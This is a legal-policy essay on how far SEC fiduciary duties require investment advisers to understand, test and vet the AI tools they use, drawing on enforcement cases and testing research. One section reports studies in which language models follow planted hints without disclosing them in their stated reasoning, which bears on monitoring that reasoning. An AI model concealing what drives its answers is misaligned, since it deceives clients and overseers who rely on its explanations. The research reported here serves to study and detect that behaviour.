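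The finding still does not establish a duty to understand the model. The SEC framed the compliance failure as a failure to prevent misleading statements, including the promise that the model would perform as described. If an adviser promises nothing about its internal AI tool, the SEC would need to connect the missing procedures to another violation they should have prevented, such as careless advice.

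### Leaving a known weakness alone

The SEC's case against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, is the closest the agency has come to punishing carelessness with a model as a breach in its own right. According to the SEC (2025), employees had recognized by March 2019 that weaknesses in certain models could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. It also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and as a result it made investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

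During the investigation, Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. It later agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement also covered the firm's unrelated requirement that departing employees declare they had not complained to any government agency.

The SEC's announcement said that Two Sigma had breached its fiduciary duties by "failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities," and it listed missing policies and poor supervision as related failures. It did not accuse the firm of lying to clients about its models, so a firm could apparently commit this breach without advertising its models. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting enforcement director, went further and said that advisers must take steps "both proactively and reactively" to limit operational risks to clients. If "proactively" means looking for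 weaknesses that nobody has reported, this requirement would cover much of what an AI user might neglect.

But Wadhwa made the remark in a press release, and the findings concerned weaknesses that the firm had known about for more than four years. The SEC announced the settlement on January 16, 2025, four days before a change of administration, so the agency's current leaders may not share Wadhwa's view of the duty.

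### How far negligence reaches

A federal appeals court applied section 206(2)'s negligence standard strictly in *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019). Robare, a small Texas advisory firm, had not adequately told clients that Fidelity, a brokerage, paid it when they invested in certain funds. The SEC found that the firm had been negligent but had not intended to deceive, and the court upheld the negligence finding even though the firm had hired compliance consultants. The court set aside a finding under section 207, which concerns willful omissions from documents filed with the SEC, because negligence alone does not make an omission willful.

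However, negligence is only the state of mind that the SEC has to prove. Section 206(2) still forbids only practices that operate as "a fraud or deceit," and Robare had left its clients with a misleading picture of its interests. When an adviser says nothing false and hides nothing, but uses a tool badly, the SEC must argue that breaching the duty of care is enough to violate the section. It took that position against Two Sigma, and no court reviewed it. A firm that contested such a charge in court could argue that carelessness is not deceit, and judges no longer have to defer to the SEC's reading of the statute.

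No adviser in the three model cases was punished for ignorance alone. AEGON had an audit report and an employee's written warning, AXA Rosenberg hid an error, and Two Sigma knew about its weaknesses for years. In the options case, UBS also had the missing risk figures in its own files.

The SEC has yet to bring a case over a model against a firm that tested competently and missed a failure that such testing could not reveal. The closest examples are the compliance finding about AXA Rosenberg's first two years and the finding that Transamerica companies advertised models without a reasonable basis. In both cases, ordinary checking would have exposed at least some of the faults. A second programmer could have reviewed AXA Rosenberg's code, and anyone could have added up the allocations in the Transamerica case.

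That gap does not prove that such a firm would be safe. The SEC has limited staff and tends to hear about models that have already lost money. A cover-up or an ignored warning also makes a case much easier to win, and a firm that merely failed to ask questions leaves less written evidence.

The pattern may also discourage firms from looking for defects, if the fiduciary breach starts when someone discovers one. The compliance rule partly removes this incentive, because failing to test can itself violate the rule.

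A firm that uses AI would also struggle to claim complete ignorance. Anyone who works with a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, soon learns that it sometimes produces false statements that sound confident. That knowledge is much vaguer than the weaknesses Two Sigma's staff had identified, but it is fairly close to what Transamerica Financial Advisors knew in August 2011, when its employees wrote that the analyst could make an error, "which is easy to do." The SEC held that undisclosed worry against the firm. An adviser who knows that a tool makes mistakes, but not how often it gets clients' tax status or retirement dates wrong, could face a similar argument.

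### What the SEC has told advisers about AI

The SEC has no rule about how well an adviser must understand its own AI system. Its staff came closest in February 2017, in guidance for robo-advisers. They suggested that these firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and explain its assumptions and limits. They also suggested written procedures for testing the code before launch and monitoring its performance afterwards. Like the AXA Rosenberg order, the guidance treats testing as part of a compliance program. The staff did not say how much a firm must learn from the tests, or what to do if they leave important questions unanswered.

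In July 2023, the SEC proposed a much more demanding rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive analytics, AI and similar technology to guide investors' behavior. A firm would have had to evaluate each technology for conflicts and eliminate or neutralize any that put its interests ahead of the investor's. Although the rule was about loyalty, firms would have had to understand their technology well to comply. If a brokerage app had learned to show customers whatever made them trade more often, for example, the firm would have had to detect that conflict before it could remove it. The proposal therefore gave no exemption for "black box" systems whose workings a firm could not explain.

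Many in the industry objected that the proposal was far too broad, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 others, including one on outsourcing by advisers. The withdrawal left the existing fiduciary duty unchanged, but it removed the only proposal that would have required firms to examine an AI system before using it with investors.

The agency now relies more on examinations, its inspections of firms. Its priorities for fiscal year 2026, published in November 2025, include checking whether firms describe their AI capabilities accurately and have adequate policies for supervising their use of AI. For automated advice, examiners also check whether the recommendations fit the investor's profile, which could catch a model that serves some clients badly even if the firm hasn't lied about it. In November 2026, InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and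 training* (2026) reported that examiners were asking firms how they train and supervise staff on technology, including AI. Advisers appear to be paying attention, since 85 percent of firms in the spring 2026 industry survey called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 points in a year, as Almazora reported.

Brian Daly, the division director, has encouraged advisers to use AI but has left the main legal questions open. In January 2026, he spoke to New York lawyers about proxy voting, in which an adviser casts shareholder votes for clients. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said AI could help with these decisions, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment.

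Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, complained that advisers had handed much of their voting to a few specialist firms, and conceded that the SEC's own past guidance may have led them to treat doing so as a legal safe harbor. The same could happen with AI if a regulator approved some tool or procedure and advisers stopped thinking about the votes themselves.

Daly addressed AI more directly in his February 3 speech to the fund industry. He said that fear of liability was slowing adoption but "should not be insurmountable," according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He pointed out that the industry had handled similar worries about quantitative models with standard disclosures and accepted compliance practices. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) lists questions he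 left unresolved, including whether AI tools could count as investment advice and who would be responsible for the information they generate. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) reports that he asked the industry for ideas on how securities law should treat AI.

The comparison with quantitative models suggests that firms should read the three model cases as a rough guide to what the SEC expects for AI. Daly's 2018 article with Maleva-Otto is more specific than his speeches. They recommended written procedures for testing and challenging new or changed models, and confirmation that a model works both before and after the firm starts using it. They wanted the checks done by people who had enough technical knowledge and were independent of the investment team. They also warned against relying on one person, because AEGON's auditors had found that nobody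 else at the company could maintain or troubleshoot the analyst's models. An advisory firm where one enthusiast set up the AI tools has the same problem.

By October, Daly was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), published by The Professions Cloud, a website that reviews AI tools for professionals. Advisers cannot treat his speeches as law, since they carry the usual warning that they may not reflect the Commission's views. But his message is consistent with the rest of the SEC's position, because the fiduciary duty and the compliance rule already apply to whatever tools a firm uses.

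A test case may take a while to appear. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 SEC enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, continuing a decline. The law firm warns clients not to read this as lower risk, because the agency's leaders do not measure success by case counts. Still, an agency that brings fewer cases will probably choose ones with clear victims and clear lies over one against an adviser that did not know enough about its software.

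### Naming the person who must understand

Australian and European regulators have been more willing to say who inside a firm must understand an automated adviser. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) issued Regulatory Guide 255 in 2016 for firms that give retail clients automated advice. Under the guide, ASIC expects at least one person in the firm to understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms, though this person need not be able to read the code. ASIC also expects suitably qualified people to review the advice regularly, and the firm to be able to suspend it if it finds an error that could harm clients.

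The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision across the European Union, issued a public statement on AI in retail investment services in May 2024. It reminded firms that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA expects those bodies to have an appropriate understanding of how their firm uses AI. The statement also covers employees' use of public chatbots for work, with or without management's approval, so a firm cannot consider only the systems it has officially bought.

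Both documents are guidance on existing law, so they carry about as much weight as the SEC staff's bulletins. Their advantage is that a supervisor can ask for the name of the person who must understand a tool that an adviser uses to prepare advice. The SEC staff have not assigned that responsibility to anyone.

The AEGON case shows why naming a responsible person is not enough. The company's prospectuses first listed an experienced manager as the sole portfolio manager of the Tactical Income Fund. According to the SEC, he knew so little about the products that when asked to approve a draft prospectus for some of the other portfolios, he forwarded it to a colleague with the message "Help." He asked the company to take his name off the Tactical Income Fund, and the chief investment officer refused. The analyst knew what rules he had put into the models, so he would have passed a test of only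 whether somebody understood the algorithm, but he did not know that the rules were wrong. The regular review by qualified people that ASIC expects might have caught the errors, and ESMA's focus on management might have stopped senior executives from ignoring the audit.

ASIC's wording is harder to apply to a large language model. Someone at AEGON could have explained the rule behind each allocation, because the analyst had written it. Nobody writes the rules a language model uses to turn a client's file into a recommendation. The person ASIC has in mind could therefore learn the system's purpose and, with enough testing, many of its risks, but not its rules in the sense the guide assumes.

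## How much an adviser can find out about an AI system

A language model has no written rules for an adviser to read, so the adviser has to learn about its failures mainly by testing it. Some failures show up in tests that any firm could run. Others are visible only to the developer (the company that trains and updates the model), and some cannot yet be detected reliably even by researchers. A fair standard of care has to treat these cases differently, because what an adviser should have known depends on what it could have found out.

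### Who could have found the failure

Advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. When a national US survey asked the same people this in 2007 and 2009, 41 percent changed their answer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these answers to test seven current language models from five companies. They gave each model the profiles of 800 households twice, once with each year's answer, and kept every other detail the same. The share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. When the researchers repeated an identical request, it changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation explains little of the difference.

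Any advisory firm could find this weakness. The audit took 47,264 requests and cost about $98. It didn't require knowing the right portfolio for anyone, because the method only compares two recommendations for the same person. But a firm that tests with a fixed set of invented clients would miss the problem, because it never changes a client's answers.

Other failures have causes that only the developer can trace. Research presented at ABFER's *Annual Conference*, a meeting of finance and economics researchers, found that further training on positive or negative text changed how much risk a model took, even when the text had nothing to do with finance. An adviser might notice that a model was taking more risk with clients' money, but without the training records the adviser could not connect this to the text or predict what else had changed.

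Developers can also look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet never sees these numbers, although developers give some specialist evaluators more access. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers could see them, but few advisory firms have the staff to use them. The method is new, and its tests include a one-layer model far smaller than any commercial system.

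Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model's explanation of its own answer is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have no directly observable standard to compare an explanation with. To judge an explanation, they would already need to know what produced the answer. Their various indirect measures rest on different ideas of what a truthful explanation is. An adviser who asks a model why it recommended a fund will get a fluent reply but has no reliable way to check whether it is true.

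These differences affect what a court could fairly expect of an adviser. If a $98 test would have exposed the failure, an adviser who never ran one is in much the same position as AXA Rosenberg, which had nobody independently check its programmers' code. If only the developer could have found the failure, a court can reasonably expect the adviser to ask the developer about it and to take note if the developer doesn't answer. If nobody could have found it, more diligence would not have helped, and the court would have to ask whether the adviser should have exposed the client to the system at all, or should at least have limited it to tasks where a person would catch a bad answer.

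A failure can also become easier to find over time. Bakshi and colleagues published their code and all the models' replies, so a check that took a research project in 2026 could be routine a year later. Since the duty of care depends on the circumstances when the advice is given, a firm that reasonably overlooked this problem in 2025 might have no excuse in 2027.

### What researchers have found by testing financial advice

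*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) describes a test of four OpenAI models. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt and six other respects, and asked each model to build every client a portfolio from a list of 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to the results to see which details about a client best predicted the recommendation. The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88 percent of the predictive weight in the allocation to equities for GPT-4o, and 55 percent for the newer GPT-5.4. Income mattered very little in most of the models.

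An adviser has to consider a client's ability to bear losses as well as her willingness. A client who calls herself adventurous but needs the money next year should not get the same portfolio as an equally adventurous 30-year-old. Ross and Lo found that a recommendation could look sensible on its own even when the model had largely ignored most of the client's profile. An employee who reads 20 recommendations and approves each one would therefore probably not notice that the model was ignoring the profiles, which becomes apparent only when someone compares many clients.

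Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, reached a more favorable view. They had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice, submitted these to GPT-5.2, and simulated people following its recommendations every year of their lives. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly all owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share they held in stocks fell after age 45. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that the researchers "were somewhat surprised by how good the advice was."

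The researchers also found faults in the model's advice. It told people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and it let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. It recommended a larger share of stocks when the researchers added "I am a man" to a request than when they labeled the same request as a woman's. This effect explained about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. An adviser could run the same check on its own tool by adding a sentence about the client's gender to its test files.

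Some faults are in behavior that a firm might not think to check. The ABFER research found that showing a model a positive image unrelated to the payoffs made it choose the risky option 16.8 percentage points more often, while its stated estimates of the odds barely changed. A firm that checked only those estimates would have missed the problem.

Fixing a known fault can create a new one. Bakshi and colleagues added a line warning the models that people's answers about risk are not very reliable. This steadied the advice from most models, but clients who had refused any risk were now told to put 22 percent of their money in stocks instead of 4 percent. Asking the client one follow-up question worked much better. When a client's answer was off by one level by mistake, a scripted exchange that cleared up the mistake reduced the resulting swing in the advice from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9.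 Instructing the models to act in the client's best interest left the swing roughly unchanged, so a firm cannot meet a fiduciary duty by writing it into the prompt.

None of these studies measured what happened to real clients who took the advice. A firm also cannot rely on clients to report a problem. In the user study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people were more satisfied with AI advisers that had an extroverted manner, even though those advisers gave worse advice.

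### What a clean test record proves

If a firm runs 300 test clients through an AI tool and finds no bad answers, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the tool's failure rate is about 1 percent. If the tool fails for a fraction p of clients, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 100 bad answers for every 10,000 clients.

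| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Bad answers per 10,000 clients at that rate | Hours to review the tests at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 |

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives an exact formula for the number of tests needed to bound the failure rate when no test fails. A bound of 1 percent requires 299 tests, and a bound of 0.01 percent requires 29,956. If the firm finds one bad answer among 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 percent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to 1934 and cites work from 1993 showing that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

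At the prices Bakshi and colleagues paid, 30,000 test requests would cost about $60, although longer answers would cost more. Most of the expense would come from judging the results. If a qualified person needs five minutes to decide whether a recommendation suits a client, 30,000 recommendations would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A firm could have another AI system grade the recommendations, but it would then need to know how often that system makes mistakes.

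An adviser who tests an AI system has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests, and tries stricter and looser definitions of failure because the estimate depends on them. An adviser might tolerate a portfolio with 5 percentage points too much in stocks but not one that puts a retiree's savings in cryptocurrency. A 1 percent failure rate might be acceptable for the smaller mistake but far too high for the larger one.

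The 3/n rule assumes that the test clients are a random sample of the firm's real clients, that the tests are independent, that the system does not change, and that reviewers recognize every bad answer. Few advisory firms will meet all four conditions.

If 2 percent of a firm's clients are Americans living abroad, with complicated taxes, a random sample of 300 client files would include about six of theirs. If the tool makes no mistakes on those six, the firm can rule out only failure rates above 39 percent for this group. The tool could be giving bad advice to more than a third of these clients while its overall failure rate stayed below 1 percent. To learn more, the firm would have to test many more files from the group. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that tests miss failures because real requests differ from test requests and because there are often vastly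 more real requests.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that rare failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. The researchers varied the details in standard question templates and took the majority answer from several attempts. With more attempts, the remaining failures became more concentrated on certain inputs. An adviser who runs each client's case through a tool eight times and takes the most common answer may therefore remove random errors but not those that affect particular kinds of client. In some combinations of model and template, the researchers saw no failures in 100,000 tests.

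Tests may also depend on one another. If a firm takes 30 client files and rewords each one ten times, it has run 300 tests, but the ten versions of a file will probably succeed or fail together. If they always do, the firm has learned only as much as it would from 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 percent.

Asking each question once can make a system look more dependable than it is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with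 text.

These percentages do not carry over to investment advice, because the researchers started from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, and the exam does not test portfolio recommendations. But the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently matters to advisers because they see the same situation many times with small variations. A firm whose tool reads scanned statements or charts should test that ability separately.

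An update can make old test results useless. In Ross and Lo's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 relied less on stated risk tolerance than GPT-4o did, which is an improvement, but it also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Requiring a model to search the web also changed the results. A firm's test results therefore apply to one version of a model with one set of tools and instructions, and the firm would need to repeat at least some tests after a significant change.

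### When many clients depend on one model

If 10,000 clients each have a 1 percent chance of getting bad advice in a given year, and their advisers make mistakes independently, about 100 clients will get bad advice that year. The total will usually fall between 80 and 120. If all 10,000 instead depend on one AI model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of an update that makes it advise everyone badly, the average is still 100 clients a year. But no one gets bad advice in 99 years out of 100, and all 10,000 clients get it in the remaining year.

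A good record means much less in the second case. A firm with scattered errors sees some every year and can learn from them, but a firm that relies on the shared model could easily go a decade without a problem and still be exposed to the same risk. In practice, an error will usually affect one type of client rather than everyone, but it can still affect many people before anybody notices. A single coding error at AXA Rosenberg caused losses in 608 client portfolios.

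Copies of the same model also add little as a check on one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten AI agents that ran the same model and bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A group of N agents with correlation ρ is equivalent to roughly N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, or about 1.4 for these ten. Together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

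Getting a second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with people's in published psychology experiments, found that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments. The two models still disagreed in some cases, and a firm could have a person review cases like these.

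How much the models overlap is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured similarity can almost disappear if researchers choose a different baseline for how independent models would behave. For example, if some questions are harder than others, even unrelated systems will tend to fail on the same ones. But if both models are wrong about the same client, the reason hardly matters to an adviser who relies on the second as a safety check.

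This problem can affect whole industries as well as single firms. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave people worse off overall once they all adopt it. If competing firms use the same tool, a client who gets poor advice from one might get the same poor advice from the others.

Human advisers' errors are not fully independent either. Many of the UBS advisers misjudged the options strategy because the same team had briefed them all. When advisers share a model and someone discovers an error, the firm can rerun every client file to find out who is affected and correct all the advice at once. Finding and correcting similar mistakes by 100 separate advisers would take far longer.

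### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

The SEC staff suggest that firms write down their reasons for recommending complex products, and a language model can produce a page of reasons in seconds. Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An adviser might hope to use this text to show that a recommendation had a reasonable basis.

Researchers test such explanations by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models difficult science questions that each model could usually answer. They hid a wrong answer in the data surrounding the question. All eleven models chose the planted answer more often than without the hint, and their reasoning often did not mention it. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5,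 which followed the hint without mentioning it at a rate 38 percentage points above its chance rate of picking that answer.

The results were better when a model had to calculate what the hint said. Most of the models then followed the hint without mentioning it only about as often as would be expected by chance. The researchers could not tell whether the models were unable to work out the hint silently or were less inclined to act on it once they had to reason openly. Stated reasoning may therefore be more trustworthy for a multistep tax calculation than for a quick judgment that a client seems cautious. However, Dhoot and colleagues did not test financial advice, and they found that the point at which a model has to show its work varies between models.

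Whether a model's reasoning mentions the information that shaped its answer also depends on where that information came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models that anyone can download. They put hints about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in records that the model had apparently retrieved. When an answer followed the hint, the reasoning was less likely to mention this if the hint came from the records, and this was true of all 15 models. An AI tool that looks up a client's emails or notes before giving advice gets its information in much the same way.

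An adviser may see only an AI system's final answer, not its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 downloadable models had followed a misleading hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half the cases. In 11.8 percent of cases, neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a reason for these results. Developers judge a chain of thought mainly by whether it leads to a correct answer, so training does little to make a model describe its own processing accurately. Ross and Lo raise the same concern about advice. A model can refer to a client's age, income and plans in its explanation and still base the portfolio almost entirely on her risk tolerance.

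An adviser can find out some of what influences a system's recommendations by changing the input, without relying on the system's explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses this method to look for factors that change a model's loan, hiring and university admission decisions without appearing in its reasoning. A firm could take several hundred client files, change only the client's marital status, and see whether the recommendations change. The firm would then know whether marital status matters, which is often what a client or regulator wants to know. It could still have overlooked some other factor, and plausible explanations from the system would not rule that out.

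### Human judgment is opaque too

A firm might object that it cannot observe how its human advisers reason either, and the evidence supports this. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) surveyed 190 professional advisers who worked with wealthy clients in Western Europe. Advisers who held more stocks themselves also held more for their clients, though this tendency weakened with age and experience. In an experiment reported in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) found that professionals' own income and risk aversion influenced what they recommended to hypothetical investors. Few advisers would tell a client that their own finances had influenced a recommendation.

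Human advisers do not always tailor their advice well either. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that they tailor portfolios to individual clients only to a limited extent. Bakshi and colleagues avoid claiming that language models advise worse than people. Any adviser who followed one unreliable answer as closely as the models did would produce the same swings.

A firm is still responsible for finding out when an AI system fails. Firms learn how human advisers go wrong through licensing exams, supervision and years of experience, and they can question an adviser who makes a strange recommendation. They have much less experience with a model that came out last month. But they can test the model in ways they can't test a person. For example, they can show it the same client 800 times with one answer changed, while a human adviser would remember the client. A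 firm therefore has less excuse for not knowing how its AI system behaves than for not knowing how its employees think.

Some would argue that an adviser who refuses to use a better tool is also being careless. The published version of Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study gives this argument some support. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that the study compared the recommendations of the 190 advisers with those of nine language models for the same ten fictional clients. Over 20 years, £100,000 grew to an estimated £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI recommendation. But a typical annual fee of 1 percent reduced the human figure to about £190,300. At any fee above 1.03 percent, even the most cautious AI would have left the client with more money.

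The comparison is more relevant to whether a client should pay for advice than to which tools an adviser should use. The AI recommendations were free, but an advisory firm using the same model would still charge for its services. The clients were fictional and wealthy, and the human advisers had answered in late 2019 and early 2020. The models also differed considerably, and some of the newer ones recommended more risk than the human advisers did. The researchers conclude that firms should test each model separately and check its advice to individual clients, because a model that does well on average can still advise some clients poorly.

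A firm cannot call a tool demonstrably better without evidence about clients like its own, including the unusual ones, and some idea of how bad the tool's worst errors are. A tool that halves ordinary mistakes may still be a poor choice if it could give the same damaging advice to every retired client at once. But the SEC staff already expect advisers to consider reasonably available alternatives, including cheaper ones. An adviser who sees strong evidence of this kind in a tool's favor and dismisses it without a reason may not have met that expectation.

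The firm can also use a tool without handing over the decision. Baeckström and Matkovskyy favor having AI write a first draft that a qualified professional can change or reject. The firm would gain experience with the tool while someone still checks each recommendation, although the professional will correct only the mistakes she can recognize. As the evidence in favor of AI advice grows, an adviser may still have good reasons not to adopt a particular system, but refusing to test one will be harder to defend.

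## Relying on vendors and outside evaluators

An adviser who cannot examine an AI system may hope to rely on someone who has. The obvious candidate is the vendor, since most advisory firms buy their AI tools, but a consultant or specialist testing group might also be suitable. Fiduciaries may rely on experts, as pension committees routinely do, but courts attach conditions that an AI vendor's own assurances do not easily meet.

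### What a fiduciary must do before trusting an expert

The usual starting point is the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Shay* (1996), an appeals decision under ERISA, the pension statute. Edward Shay was the president and chairman of Pacific Architects and Engineers, which mainly held real estate, much of it in Japan. In 1974 he sold about 40 percent of the company's stock to an employee share-ownership plan. In 1988 the plan sold the stock back to him for $14.40 a share. Two senior executives who worked for Shay acted for the plan. Before they saw the accounting firm Arthur Young's valuation, they agreed to let the firm set the price. They completed the sale a day after receiving the valuation.

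Pacific's net assets were worth more than $83 a share. Arthur Young got from there to $14.40 by applying discounts:

- It took 60 percent off Pacific's half of a Japanese property venture, which brings the figure down to roughly $47.
- It took off at least another 40 percent because a minority owner cannot control the company, which leaves about $28.
- It then halved the remainder because the shares were hard to sell.

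Arthur Young cited the volatile Japanese property market as a reason for each of these discounts, so it may have counted the same risk three times. Six months earlier it had discounted the property venture by only 40 percent, and it did not explain the change. With that earlier figure and the historical averages Arthur Young cited for the other discounts, the same method gives about $28 a share, twice what the employees' plan received.

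The court held that hiring an independent expert is evidence of a careful investigation but not a complete defense. The fiduciary must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make certain that reliance on the advice is reasonably justified under the circumstances. Shay's colleagues had to make an honest effort to read the report, understand it, and question whatever did not make sense, but they did not have to become experts in valuing companies. If they still had doubts after talking to Arthur Young, they should have asked a second firm to review the work.

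Judge O'Scannlain argued in dissent that fiduciaries use experts "precisely because they are not qualified to do the appraisal themselves," and should be able to rely on an expert they have chosen carefully and informed accurately. His objection is stronger for AI than it was for Pacific's shares. An executive can see that a discount has jumped by 20 percentage points, but few financial advisers could spot a comparable warning sign in a technical report on a language model. But the majority's answer still works, because an adviser who cannot tell whether an evaluation makes sense can pay someone else to read it.

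Shay's colleagues had to prove that they had been careful because they had a conflict of interest. Fiduciaries without a conflict are in an easier position. In a case about a missing tax filing, the Ninth Circuit (2015) ruled for the fiduciaries because the plaintiff had no evidence that they had failed any part of the test. An adviser who simply buys a tool would probably get similar treatment, but one who takes a commission from the vendor would be closer to the position of Shay's colleagues.

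The Ninth Circuit also applied the test to an employer that had relied on its regular investment adviser. In *Tibble v. Edison*, a retirement plan held retail shares of several funds when cheaper institutional shares existed. The employer argued that its investments were too small to qualify for the institutional shares. According to Mondaq's *Tibble Part 2*, experts for both sides testified that fund companies often waive the minimum investment when a large plan asks. Relying on its adviser did not excuse the employer from asking for a waiver, which might have saved the employees money.

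### Delegating the work

If an AI system manages accounts as well as informing the adviser's decisions, the adviser more closely resembles a trustee who delegates work to an agent. Trust law once largely forbade trustees to delegate investment decisions. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model statute that most US states have adopted, permits it but requires the trustee to use reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does so is not liable for the agent's decisions.

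An advisory firm would like the same protection, but the Act gives the beneficiary something in exchange. The beneficiary loses a claim against the trustee, but the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, so the trust has a claim against the agent if it breaches that duty. AI vendors usually accept much less responsibility than an investment manager would. Their software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about what the customer has paid and disclaim any promise that the output is correct. According to the Act's official commentary, a trustee could not prudently accept a contract that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. A firm that signs a vendor's standard terms therefore has a weak argument that it has transferred its responsibility to the vendor along with the work.

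The Act also requires continued monitoring, which matters more for software than for people. A human manager rarely changes her whole method suddenly, so a quarterly review will usually catch a problem, but a vendor can replace the model behind a tool at any time. The adviser could use the contract to require notice of each new version and time to test it.

### Applying the test to a language-model vendor

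Suppose an advisory firm with 12 employees licenses a tool that drafts portfolio recommendations. A small software company sells the tool, which runs on a language model from one of the large developers.

The firm can start by checking the vendor's qualifications. In a pension case on Justia, a legal database, a court thought that the trustee Joseph Bisceglia had chosen his investment adviser prudently. Bisceglia's accountant had recommended the adviser, Bisceglia had contacted other clients, and the adviser was objectively well qualified. The advisory firm can similarly call the AI vendor's other customers, who will know whether the tool is reliable in daily use and whether the vendor answers support calls. They are less likely to know how often the tool gives bad advice, because most firms in the 2026 industry survey had no written procedures for testing AI output. The vendor may not know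 either, since it did not build the underlying model.

Giving the expert complete information is harder. Arthur Young needed financial statements and property appraisals. Someone evaluating the AI tool would need to know how many of the firm's clients are retired, live abroad or have irregular incomes, and whether a person will review each recommendation. The developer had none of this information when it tested the model. Developers publish results on subjects such as coding, mathematics and resistance to misuse, but an adviser cannot tell from a high mathematics score whether the model will account for a client's need for her money next year. The software company may have run tests closer to financial advice, but probably with invented clients.

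Reliance on a vendor's report is also hard to justify because the vendor wants to make a sale. The *Howard* court worried that a self-interested fiduciary could sway a valuation by choosing the appraiser or limiting what the appraiser learned. A vendor that evaluates its own product chooses the tests and which results customers see. It can also restrict outside checking by contract, and some software licenses forbid customers to publish test results or probe how the product works. If one firm finds a serious failure but is forbidden to tell other firms, each of them has to discover it separately.

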